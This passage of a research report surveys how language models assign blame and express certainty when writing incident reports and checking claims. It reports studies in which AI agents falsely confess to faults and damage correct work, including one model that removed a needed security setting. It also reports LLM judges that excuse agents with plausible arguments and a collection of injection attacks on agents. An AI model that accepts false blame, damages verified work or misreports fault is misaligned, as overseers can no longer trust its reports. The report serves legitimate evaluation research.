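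The auditor also depended on the agents' accusations in defective cases. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 95% of the auditor's answers were steps that some agent had already proposed. When no agent had proposed the true origin, the auditor found it from the reports in 4.1% of cases, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Given the full paperwork for the same cases, it found the origin 60.3% of the time. The auditor could therefore work out many of the answers, but rarely did when it relied on the agents' accusations.

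Reports and paperwork differ in many ways, so the study next removed only the words "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports before the auditor read them. Everything else stayed, including the agents' descriptions of what they had seen.

| Agents | Their suggestions | Auditor correct with the field | Auditor correct without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
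| GPT-4.1 Mini | Included the right step | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Included the right step | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Deleting the field helped a lot when the agents were wrong and did some harm when they were right. Whether it pays overall depends on how often each happens:

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ_wrong + P(right) × Δ_right

Here Δ is the overall change in the auditor's accuracy, P(wrong) and P(right) are the shares of cases with wrong and right suggestions, and Δ_wrong and Δ_right are the changes in the last column of the table. For both models, the break-even point is about one wrong suggestion in four. Claude Haiku's suggestions were wrong in about 27% of cases, and deleting the field barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy, from 63.2% to 63.5%. GPT-4.1 Mini's suggestions were wrong in about 60% of cases, far above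 the break-even point.

The paper therefore suggests putting observations and conclusions in separate fields, rather than deleting the existing field everywhere. An organisation can then hide the conclusions from whoever has to check them and still show them to everyone else. The paper also suggests measuring how reliable the conclusions are on representative cases with known answers. For a report that may accuse a person, hiding the conclusions from the checker by default seems safer, because repeating a false accusation usually does more harm than missing a helpful hint.

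Deleting a wrong suggestion raised accuracy in every further test, by 8.5 to 39.0 points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors. A more capable auditor was not always more independent. Without the field, GPT-5 found the right step in 28.1% of a sample of GPT-4.1 Mini cases, less often than the much smaller Qwen3-30B did. In a second simulation, where software passed through six vendors, the gains from deletion were 47.7 and 61.1 points.

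The loss from deleting a correct suggestion varied much more. It ranged from 1.5 to 30.0 points with the stronger auditors, and the software simulation showed no clear loss. An organisation can't assume that its loss will be close to the 14.7 points in the table.

All the cases in both simulations are synthetic. The deletion experiment was an exploratory follow-up, although the researcher fixed the protocols for the stronger auditors and the software chain before collecting their data. The study's original hypothesis was that sharing responsibility makes agents worse at raising the alarm as the chain gets longer, and the results didn't support it.

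Datadog's drafts had a milder version of the same problem. The models sometimes repeated early chat messages that later ones had corrected. For instance, one message stated that an incident affected all regions, and a later one narrowed this to customers connected to US West. Early messages in an outage are often guesses, so a model that gives them too much weight may present a first suspicion as a finding.

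### Reading sequence as cause

A log shows what happened and in what order. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody reading a finished transcript can tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the system to its state before the failure, changing only the suspected cause, letting the system run on, and comparing the results.

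A pattern in the records can mislead. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks came through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure is therefore little reason to blame those responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, there was no clear effect in either direction. Similarly, a company that changes its software ten times a day will find a recent change before almost every outage, whatever caused the outage.

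Replays also need to be checked against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of 24 system states and compared them with the original runs. With simulated tool failures switched on, the copies departed from the original in 9 or 20 of the 24 states, depending on the failure rate. The saved copies had left out the position of the random number generator. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, because they always agreed.

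The order in which agents acted also doesn't show which one introduced an error and which merely passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly finds the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Finding the culprit requires comparing what each agent received with what it produced.

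Guo and colleagues built a method that makes this comparison at selected handoffs between agents. Telling the model only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding findings about how each agent used its sources made the model 2.4 to 3.4 points more accurate at naming the decisive step.

### Accepting blame for correct work

Models also accept unfounded blame. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which an agent receives a false accusation about correct work that it has either just done or taken over from an earlier session. The files contain the reasons for the work, but the facts that would refute the accusation are somewhere the agent can't look, such as a partner company's system. The right response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

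In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The setting is correct and no replacement certificate exists, so removing the setting would cut off secure access to the site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but removed it anyway. Three other models kept the setting and asked for the provider to check.

Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work with files and tools. They counted a false confession when the agent at least partly accepted the accusation. They counted damage when something that depended on the work failed afterwards. Results for six of the models show the range:

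| Model | False confessions | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.53% | 12.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.71% | 19.66% |
| Grok 4.5 | 28.97% | 27.30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.00% | 48.20% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.84% | 60.06% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.73% | 60.00% |

The two Claude models damaged work more often than they accepted blame. In 11.52% of runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence that the work was correct and then damaged it. Checking only what an agent writes about fault would miss these cases. The figures for accepting blame are less certain than those for damage. They come from an LLM judge that matched expert labels in 85.0% of the runs checked, while the damage was measured by a fixed replay.

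The location of the accusation also mattered. When it was in the project's background files, agents accepted it and made the damaging change in 39.7% of runs. An agent may treat such a file as an established part of the job, much as the supply-chain auditor treated the agents' suggestions.

A written rule required the agent to have new evidence that it could check for itself before undoing or deleting any verified work. With this rule, false confessions fell from 39.39% to 17.26% and damage fell from 41.89% to 13.15% across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each run in four different programs. A separate mechanism that blocked irreversible actions when the transcript already looked like a false confession reduced damage further, to 10.82%.

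Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, which makes these remedies look better than they would if some were justified. An agent that refused to change anything would never damage the work, but real complaints are often justified. The supply-chain study found that suppressing suggestions can have a downside when they are right, and an evidence rule could have a similar one. Mao and colleagues propose testing justified accusations next.

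### How often models find the real culprit

In automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with logs from 127 systems. According to *Audit Without Verification*, the best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

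Later results are better, though they depend heavily on what the log contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs and outputs. Their default method identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3% when it also had the correct answer to the task. Its accuracy for steps fell to 17% without the agents' inputs and the system's description. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the original Who&When cases can't be settled reliably from the logs provided, although each has a labelled culprit.

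Guo and colleagues report average accuracy of 66.8% in naming the agent at fault and 57.6% in naming the step, over five sets of failures. The model was not given the correct answer. Accuracy for steps was 80.9% on one set with artificial errors but only 31.0% on one with natural failures. The artificial errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Each repeats the start of a successful run exactly, followed by an inserted error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection includes only errors that turned success into failure. The culprit is therefore known, but an inserted error may leave traces that a natural one wouldn't.

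Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces. A simple word-based classifier picked out 95–100% of the inserted errors in two of the systems. It looked at each step in isolation, so it can't have checked whether a step contradicted what came before. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were right 56–59% of the time on one of those systems.

Two small models trained on that system's labels scored 99.7–100%, but these scores overstated how well the models worked. The original runs had no ordinary reasoning text after the error, and the models had learned to rely on its absence. When the researchers added such text, the scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

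Scoring can also reward indiscriminate blame. On Aegis, a benchmark where models must identify every faulty agent in a conversation, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent. With partial credit, the rule scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 20.7%.

Models can also wrongly excuse an agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that decide whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault or the task's. The best judge could run the code itself and came close to human agreement (a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Weaker judges tended to defend the agent with plausible arguments and blame the task.

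Who&When and Who&When Pro both present a failed run and require the model to name a culprit. A high score shows that a model can often find the culprit when there is one, but not that it would decline to name one when the log doesn't contain enough evidence, which a model must be able to do when it writes incident reports.

### How closely models' blame matches people's

Models and people often assign different amounts of blame even when they have the facts. Yu and colleagues asked 32 models to rate people's responsibility and blame in short stories as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human label in 58% of cases. Its ranking of the people within a story had a correlation of 0.627 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. The benchmark kept only questions on which both human experts agreed, so the models did not lose points on questions the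 experts disputed.

Most models matched human judgements of responsibility more often than judgements of blame, but they were better at ranking people by blame. They could often tell who deserved more blame but not how much. This is a reason to distrust words such as "careless" or "negligent", which imply a particular degree of blame, even when a model's report has identified the right person. The study compares models with human judgements of complete stories, whereas an incident record may leave out what a person knew or was obliged to do.

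### Two sentences of the outage report

The third sentence of the constructed outage report is "The change caused the outage." A model could write this for several reasons. The engineer deployed the change at 14:02 and errors rose at 14:09, so the model may mistake sequence for cause. It may also repeat the chat message "maybe the deploy?" without the "maybe" or the question mark. A template with a "Root cause" field would add pressure to name a cause.

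The rollback came at 14:31, the database failover finished at 14:36, and the error rate had recovered by 14:40, so either could have ended the outage. A better test would be to run the same traffic through two copies of the shop that differ only in the configuration change. Until then, the record shows only that errors rose seven minutes after the change and that the change is one possible cause.

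The fourth sentence is "The engineer carelessly skipped the required test." Nothing in the record mentions a test, so the model can't have repeated this from the chat or inferred it from the order of events. A loaded question such as "Which safeguard did the engineer skip?" could produce it, and so could a form with a field called "Human error". A neutral version would be "Does the record show that anyone departed from a required procedure? 'No' and 'the record doesn't show' are acceptable answers."

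A form that separates observations from conclusions might look like this for the constructed outage:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | The engineer deployed a change at 14:02. Errors rose at 14:09. The engineer rolled the change back at 14:31. A database failover finished at 14:36. Errors had recovered by 14:40. |
| Suggested causes and their source | The deployment (a chat message that reads "maybe the deploy?") |
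| Evidence still needed | A controlled test of the change, and the reason for the database failover |
| Duties and whether anyone breached them | The record contains no rule about tests and no test results. |

A second reviewer, human or model, could read the form without the suggested causes, write down a view, and then read the suggestions. This gives the reviewer a chance to notice the failover before anyone points to the engineer, and the chat message is still available in case it is right.

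## Splitting a text into claims and grading how certain and how blaming each one sounds

To judge whether a text contains unsupported confidence or blame, a checker first needs to list its claims. The checker then grades how certain each claim sounds and, if it concerns someone's conduct, how much blame it places. Graders should not consult the logs at this stage, because knowing whether a claim is true can affect how certain its wording seems.

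### Splitting sentences without losing their hedges

Fact-checking programs usually split a text into claims, look for evidence on each, and judge them one at a time. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) cites a list of common splitting errors: leaving out context, ambiguity, splitting too finely, and changing the meaning. Dropping a hedge changes the meaning, as does dropping an attribution (a phrase identifying whose view a claim is).

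Take a constructed sentence: "The council's engineer thinks the new drain may cause flooding because its outlet is too narrow."

| Bad split | Good split |
|---|---|
| The new drain causes flooding. | The new drain may cause flooding (the engineer's view). |
| The outlet is too narrow. | The drain's outlet is too narrow (the engineer's view). |
| – | The narrow outlet is the reason the drain may cause flooding (the engineer's view). |

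The bad split turns "may cause" into "causes" and the engineer's opinion into a fact. It also drops the link between the outlet and the flooding. Anyone who checked this version would blame the writer for overconfidence that came from the split.

To split a text by hand:

1. Mark every word that weakens, strengthens or limits a statement. These include hedges, boosters, "not", conditions such as "if", and attributions such as "the engineer thinks".
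2. Write a separate claim for each thing that evidence could contradict by itself. Copy each marked word into every claim it covers and no others. In the example, "thinks" covers all three claims, but "may" doesn't cover the width of the outlet.
3. Write out causal links, such as those introduced by "because", as claims of their own.
4. Write out what the sentence takes for granted. "The required test" assumes that something required a test.
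5. Replace pronouns with names, and put anything you have inferred in brackets.
6. For each claim, ask whether the original sentence could be true and the claim false. If so, the split has added something.

Step 6 catches claims that the split has strengthened but not those it has weakened. A sentence saying that the drain causes flooding also supports the claim that it may cause flooding, so a split that wrongly added "may" would pass. Comparing the marked words in the sentence with those in the claims catches both errors.

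Programs can do much of this. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which uses a language model to split text into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." In the paper's evaluation, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source. This is the same test as step 6, so the result is good evidence that Claimify rarely strengthens a claim, but it wouldn't show whether Claimify drops boosters.

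Some programs have explicit rules for hedges. The prompt Liu and colleagues use to check splits rejects any that drop "might", "could" or "likely". *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) has a rule to keep such words and a checklist of 27 reporting verbs. But another of its rules splits "A because B" into A and B, which loses the causal link. In an incident report, that link is often the claim that assigns blame. The paper also shows that a model asked to repair its own split can introduce new errors while fixing old ones, so a repaired split needs checking again.

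A fact-checking tool may also discard claims that matter for blame. The program by Liu and colleagues extracts only factual information, so it could drop the word "carelessly" as an opinion.

Splitting can also go too far. Liu and colleagues keep a claim and its details together but score them separately. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes one core claim with two details, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, that counts as one error out of three, and the whole claim isn't marked wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, these scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.89 to 0.91. This result shows how well the method estimates the share of a text that is correct, but not whether it preserves hedges.

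The same layout works for grading certainty as long as the hedge stays with the core claim, because evidence can't contradict "may" by itself the way it can contradict a year. A workable rule is to stop splitting when the remaining details rest on the same evidence and are stated with equal certainty.

### Grading certainty by hand

For a short text, a scale with five grades is enough. The examples are constructed.

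| Grade | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Booster | "The pump clearly caused the leak." |
| 3 | Flat statement | "The pump caused the leak." |
| 2 | Strong hedge | "The pump probably caused the leak." |
| 1 | Weak hedge | "The pump may have caused the leak." |
| 0 | Left open | "The inspection did not show what caused the leak." |

The grades are ordered, but the steps between them aren't equal. In the reader experiments by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, people relied on flat statements about as often as on statements with boosters, so grades 3 and 4 should require equally good evidence. When a text attributes a claim to someone, the grader grades the attributed claim and notes whose view it is. For example, "The engineer thinks the drain may cause flooding" gets a 1, with the engineer as its source.

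Two people should grade separately and then compare their grades, because careful readers disagree. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), three experts and eleven other coders rated the assertiveness of 800 texts from 0 to 10. On average, each coder's ratings correlated with the mean rating at about 0.7. An automatic grader can't be expected to match one reader much better than readers match each other.

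### Word lists, trained classifiers and LLM judges

Software can grade how certain a claim sounds by looking up its words in a list, running a small model trained on human ratings, or prompting an LLM judge for a score. All three grade only the wording. Measuring how sure the generating model was when it wrote the claim requires other methods.

A word list takes almost no computing power to run. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled one in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, using 115 expressions from older psychology studies. Each expression has a value based on 336 human ratings on average. "Toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. If a text contains several expressions, the program averages their values.

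The main weakness of a word list is that a flat statement contains no certainty words to look up. A list can also give the wrong value to a word with more than one meaning. "Can" has a value of 0.57, which makes no sense for "The pump can move 40 litres a minute", where it describes an ability.

Duan and colleagues tested whether the list gave higher scores to models' right answers than to their wrong ones, but not whether it agrees with readers' ratings of whole sentences. It did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where it scored 0.41 and chance is 0.5. Such a failure could come from the list or from the model's poor choice of words, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately the list grades.

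*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (September 2025) has the most useful comparison of the other two methods. It compares LLM judges with DistilRoBERTa, a small language model trained for the study to predict human certainty ratings from 0 to 100. The table gives the square roots of the study's average squared errors, which are in points on the rating scale, and the estimated cost and time of grading answers to the SimpleQA benchmark.

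| Method | Typical error (points) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on human ratings | 7 | almost nothing | 1.3 seconds |
| Small classifier trained on model-made labels | 9 | almost nothing | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-5 asked directly for a score | 14 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| GPT-5-mini asked directly for a score | 14 | $0.11 | 578 seconds |
| GPT-5 with the "decisiveness" prompt | 17 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
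| GPT-5-mini with the "decisiveness" prompt | 20 | $0.67 | 551 seconds |

The decisiveness prompt comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva's work on expressed certainty. A simpler request for a score did better with both models.

These errors are probably smaller than users would see in practice, because the test left out the sentences that people found hardest to rate. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences. They discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average that their most reliable raters gave for that level of certainty, then kept only the 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings left. Only 64 of those came from the "high confidence" level, so the test provides little evidence about very confident wording, which matters most in a search for overconfidence. Models wrote all the sentences as answers to short factual questions, with instructions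 to express a set level of certainty.

A classifier can do much worse on text unlike its training data. Ghafouri and colleagues drew their 800 texts equally from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing and explanations by a language model. After further training on the human ratings, GPT-4o had less than half the squared error of earlier methods.

They then trained on four of the sources and tested on the fifth. GPT-4o's average error was 1.08, in standardised units that aren't comparable with the points above. Llama 3.2 11B, which they added in 2025, did better at 0.87. Averaging the published results in the same way gives 1.26 for GPT-4o with only a prompt and 1.71 for an older classifier made for science news. If the units are standardised in the usual way, giving every text the average rating would give an error of about 1, so even the best model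 did only slightly better than that on a new kind of text.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the trained GPT-4o's scores with 1,868 ratings from 467 people in the United States. The texts were GPT's explanations, both the originals and versions rewritten to sound more or less assertive. The overall correlation was 0.593 (the paper's text gives 0.55). Among the less assertive versions alone it was 0.048, practically zero, so the model could distinguish cautious texts from forceful ones but couldn't rank the cautious ones.

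LLM judges need no training and cost almost nothing to run on a single report. Their typical error is grading how plausible a claim is instead of how sure it sounds. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when the statement it came with agreed with their prior knowledge. People showed the same bias, but much less strongly. One way to check a judge for this bias is to have it grade a claim twice, the second time with the particulars replaced by letters, as in "A probably caused B". A large difference between the grades suggests that the judge relied on prior knowledge of the subject.

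The prompt also determines what a score refers to. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) asked GPT-OSS 120B to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The prompt told the model to state the main result first, to reduce the risk that the three scores referred to different claims. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. Thelwall noted that the model might have used an article's topic as a cue. The study was about how models read the articles, so it didn't compare the scores with human ratings, but a model that judges incident reports needs that comparison.

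For one report, hand grading by two people is safest, with an LLM judge as a third opinion. For thousands of reports, a small trained classifier is cheaper and may be more accurate. But given the poor results on unfamiliar sources, users should first test it on sentences from their own reports, including plenty of flat ones.

### Turning words into numbers

The numbers in word lists come from studies in which people state what probability a word conveys. In the list by Duan and colleagues, "likely" averages 65.5% and "very likely" averages 85.3%. Averages don't show how much readers disagree, so some organisations fix the meanings in advance.

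The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203) in 2015. The directive gives analysts two sets of seven terms for probability. It strongly encourages them to use only one set and requires a disclaimer in any report that mixes the two. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out a different scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

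| ICD 203 terms | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
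| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The ICD 203 ranges don't overlap, while several of the IPCC's are nested, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The same probability can therefore get different words. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC scale. An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" under the IPCC scale. Readers took "likely" to mean 65.5% on average, which falls within ICD 203's range but just below the IPCC's. Anyone who converts these words into numbers should record which scale they used, and shouldn't assume that a model followed either.

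Both organisations separate the likelihood of something from confidence in the evidence for it. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone who knows nothing about a fault might also say there is a 50% chance that a certain part caused it, without any evidence for that figure. The percentage alone doesn't show this difference, so Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

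In the IPCC guidance, confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far that evidence agrees. The guidance states that confidence is not a probability. In ICD 203, confidence can rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic.

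ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. In "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", a hurried reader could think "high" describes the likelihood of the attack. Two sentences are clearer: "The drain is likely to flood. Our confidence in this is low because nobody has measured the flow."

The American rules grew out of intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used confidence terms without explaining them. In 2004, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence", and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

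Published scales don't guarantee consistent use. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's terms inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. The guidance itself makes the scales slightly harder to separate, because a finding with a stated probability implies high or very high confidence unless the authors say otherwise.

Incident reports can also adopt the IPCC's rule that, where one finding depends on another, authors should grade the certainty of the cause and the effect separately. For example, someone reading a graph can be certain that errors rose without knowing why.

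### How models and people read these words

Models and people mostly put probability words in the same order, but don't always give the words the same values. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, to assign each of eleven such expressions a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

Models and people differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to 0 and the other as close to 50. A report that calls a cause "possible" will therefore mean different things to different readers.

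Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other expressions, including "unlikely". So when a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may understand the risk to be lower than the number the model gives for that word. A model used as a judge could, for the same reason, rate hedged claims as more certain than people would. The human studies are decades old, so some of the gap may come from changes in how people use the words.

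The study also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a matching word, and later asking what number that word meant. The average error was 4.49 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.71 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. The test is easy to run, and a model that fails it shouldn't be used to grade certainty.

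Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent but sometimes caused new errors. At least once, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, reversed the scale while explaining its answer and rated "impossible" at 90%. A grading prompt should state what both ends of the scale mean, and someone should still check the answers for reversals.

Duan and colleagues report much larger gaps, but for a different quantity. Their value for "likely" is 0.000 for GPT-4o and 0.655 for people, and their value for "very likely" is 0.355 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for people. A program chose the GPT-4o values that best predicted whether its answers to a set of science questions were right. GPT-4o wasn't asked what the words mean. The zero therefore suggests that answers containing "likely" were often wrong, not that GPT-4o reads the word as "impossible".

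Even that conclusion is shaky, because "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all have exactly the same value for GPT-4o, which may mean that the program had few examples of each. The human values are the right ones for grading how a text sounds, because the readers are people. The fitted values can help predict whether GPT-4o is right, and they did better at this than the human list.

### Grading blame

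Certainty and blame need separate grades. "The engineer skipped the test" and "The engineer carelessly skipped the test" sound equally certain, but the second adds an accusation of carelessness. A grader can find the level of a blame claim by asking four questions and writing down the words that answer each one.

| Question | Level if the answer is yes | Typical wording | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
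| Does the claim tie someone to the event? | Involvement | A name, job title or team | "The engineer's report describes the fault." |
| Does it link them to the harm? | Causal contribution | "caused", "led to", "because of" | "The rain led to delays." |
| Does it say or imply that they broke a duty? | Breach of a duty | "failed to", "should have", "skipped" | "The server failed to respond." |
| Does it say what they knew, intended or disregarded? | Culpable state of mind | "carelessly", "knowingly", "ignored the warning" | "The program ignored the blank lines." |

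A claim's grade is the highest level of blame it expresses, whether or not it also expresses the lower levels. A job title can identify a person as surely as a name. If only one engineer was on duty at 14:02, colleagues will know who "an engineer" was. As with certainty, the grader also records whether the accusation is the text's own or attributed to someone else.

There appear to be few published tests of automatic blame detectors on model output, and none of the certainty graders above measures blame. In their study of false accusations, Mao, Qian and colleagues used an LLM judge to detect whether an agent accepted blame, not whether a text blamed someone else. Yu, Kong and colleagues tested models' judgments of how much blame people in a story deserved. Working out what a text alleges is a different task and may be easier, but that needs testing.

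For now, a word list based on the table can pick out sentences for a person to grade. It will raise false alarms and miss blame that isn't expressed by any single word. An LLM judge can suggest a level, as long as the prompt doesn't assume there is blame. It is safer to ask "Does this sentence state or imply that someone broke a duty? If so, quote the words. If not, answer 'no'" than "Who does this sentence blame?"

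### The outage report as eight claims

The five sentences of the constructed outage report contain eight claims. "Taken for granted" marks a claim that the sentence assumes without stating it.

| | Claim | Wording in the report | Certainty | Blame level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer deployed a configuration change at 14:02. | "An engineer deployed a configuration change" | 3 | Involvement |
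| 2 | Checkout errors rose from 0.2% to 11% at 14:09. | "Checkout errors rose" | 3 | None |
| 3 | The change caused the outage. | "caused" | 3 | Causal contribution, through the engineer's change |
| 4 | A test was required. | "the required test" | 3, taken for granted | None by itself, but it supplies the duty for claim 5 |
| 5 | The engineer skipped the test. | "skipped" | 3 | Breach of a duty |
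| 6 | The engineer was careless in skipping it. | "carelessly" | 3 | Culpable state of mind |
| 7 | Someone rolled the change back at 14:31. | "Rolling back at 14:31" | 3, taken for granted | None |
| 8 | The rollback fixed the problem. | "fixed" | 3 | None by itself, but it supports claim 3 |

Every claim gets a 3 for certainty, so the report states that the engineer was careless as confidently as it states the time of the deployment. The report contains no hedges or boosters, so searching it for a list of such words would turn up nothing to grade.

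The fourth sentence shows why the split has to include a sentence's unstated assumptions. A reader who objects that the engineer did run the test has still accepted that a test was required. If claim 4 is missing from the list, nobody will look for the rule requiring the test. "Carelessly" also needs its own row, because a log showing a skipped test would support claim 5 but would not be evidence of the engineer's state of mind.

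Claim 2 contains two percentages and a time but stays in one row because all three come from the same graph. Claims 7 and 8 come from one short sentence but need separate rows because a log entry can confirm that the rollback took place without showing that it ended the outage.

Some of the blame appears only when the claims are read together. Claim 3 names a change but not a person, so a program that graded it alone would miss the blame it places on the engineer, whom claim 1 identifies as having made the change. Claim 8 strengthens the accusation, because readers will take a successful reversal as proof that the change was at fault. After grading each row, the checker should therefore consider all the claims that bear on each person and record the highest level of blame they imply together. For the engineer, that level is a culpable state of mind, which the five-sentence report states without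 hedging.

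## Checking a text against its sources

Models can add unsupported claims even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests models on summarising a supplied document. Hallucination rates there ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models of four large developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). Anyone who has the same document can look for these errors by checking each claim in the text against it.

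### Three questions for each claim

1. Which passages bear on the claim? Copy them out, including any that count against it.
2. Do they support its content, meaning who did what, when and how much?
3. Do they support it as strongly as the text states it?

Suppose a doctor's note reads "The rash may be a reaction to the new soap," and a summary reads "The rash is a reaction to the new soap." The rash, the soap and the link between them all come from the note, so the content matches. But the doctor only raised a possibility and the summary states it as fact, so the summary fails the third question.

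The answers lead to one of four verdicts: supported as stated, possible but stated as fact, without support, or contradicted.

A source may state the same claim more strongly in one place than in another. Thelwall found that discussion sections are often more cautious, so a summary that matches an article's abstract can still overstate the result. Checking the summary against the most detailed account is safer.

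A record can also contain opinions. A chat message that blames a supplier is evidence that someone blamed the supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier was at fault. The supply-chain auditor missed this distinction when it repeated other agents' suspicions.

The checker should read the original source, not a summary. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had a model sort 74 Japanese medical videos into real and fake. It mistook one of the 64 fake videos for real when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. However, with full transcripts it also called six of the ten real videos fake. The task was to judge whether the videos were true, not whether a source supported a text, but a model checking for support also can't use a passage that a summary has left out.

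### How well support checkers work

A support checker is a program that decides whether a document supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* compares such programs on 11 datasets. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

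The oldest type still in use is the entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Other small models learn from artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. An LLM judge gets the document and the claim in a prompt. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared all three types on six of the datasets using macro-F1, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

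| Checker | Type | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 85.9 |
| o3 | LLM judge | 84.8 |
| MiniCheck | Small model trained on artificial examples | 81.4 |
| AlignScore | Entailment model | 80.5 |
| FactCG | Small model trained on artificial examples | 80.3 |

A general model isn't always better than a small specialised one. GPT-4o scored 78.0, below all three small models in the table.

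In mid-November 2026, the best published average on the full leaderboard was about 79.5% balanced accuracy, and the top five systems were within one point of each other. All five were "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, also report 79.5% for their own system. That system questions three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree.

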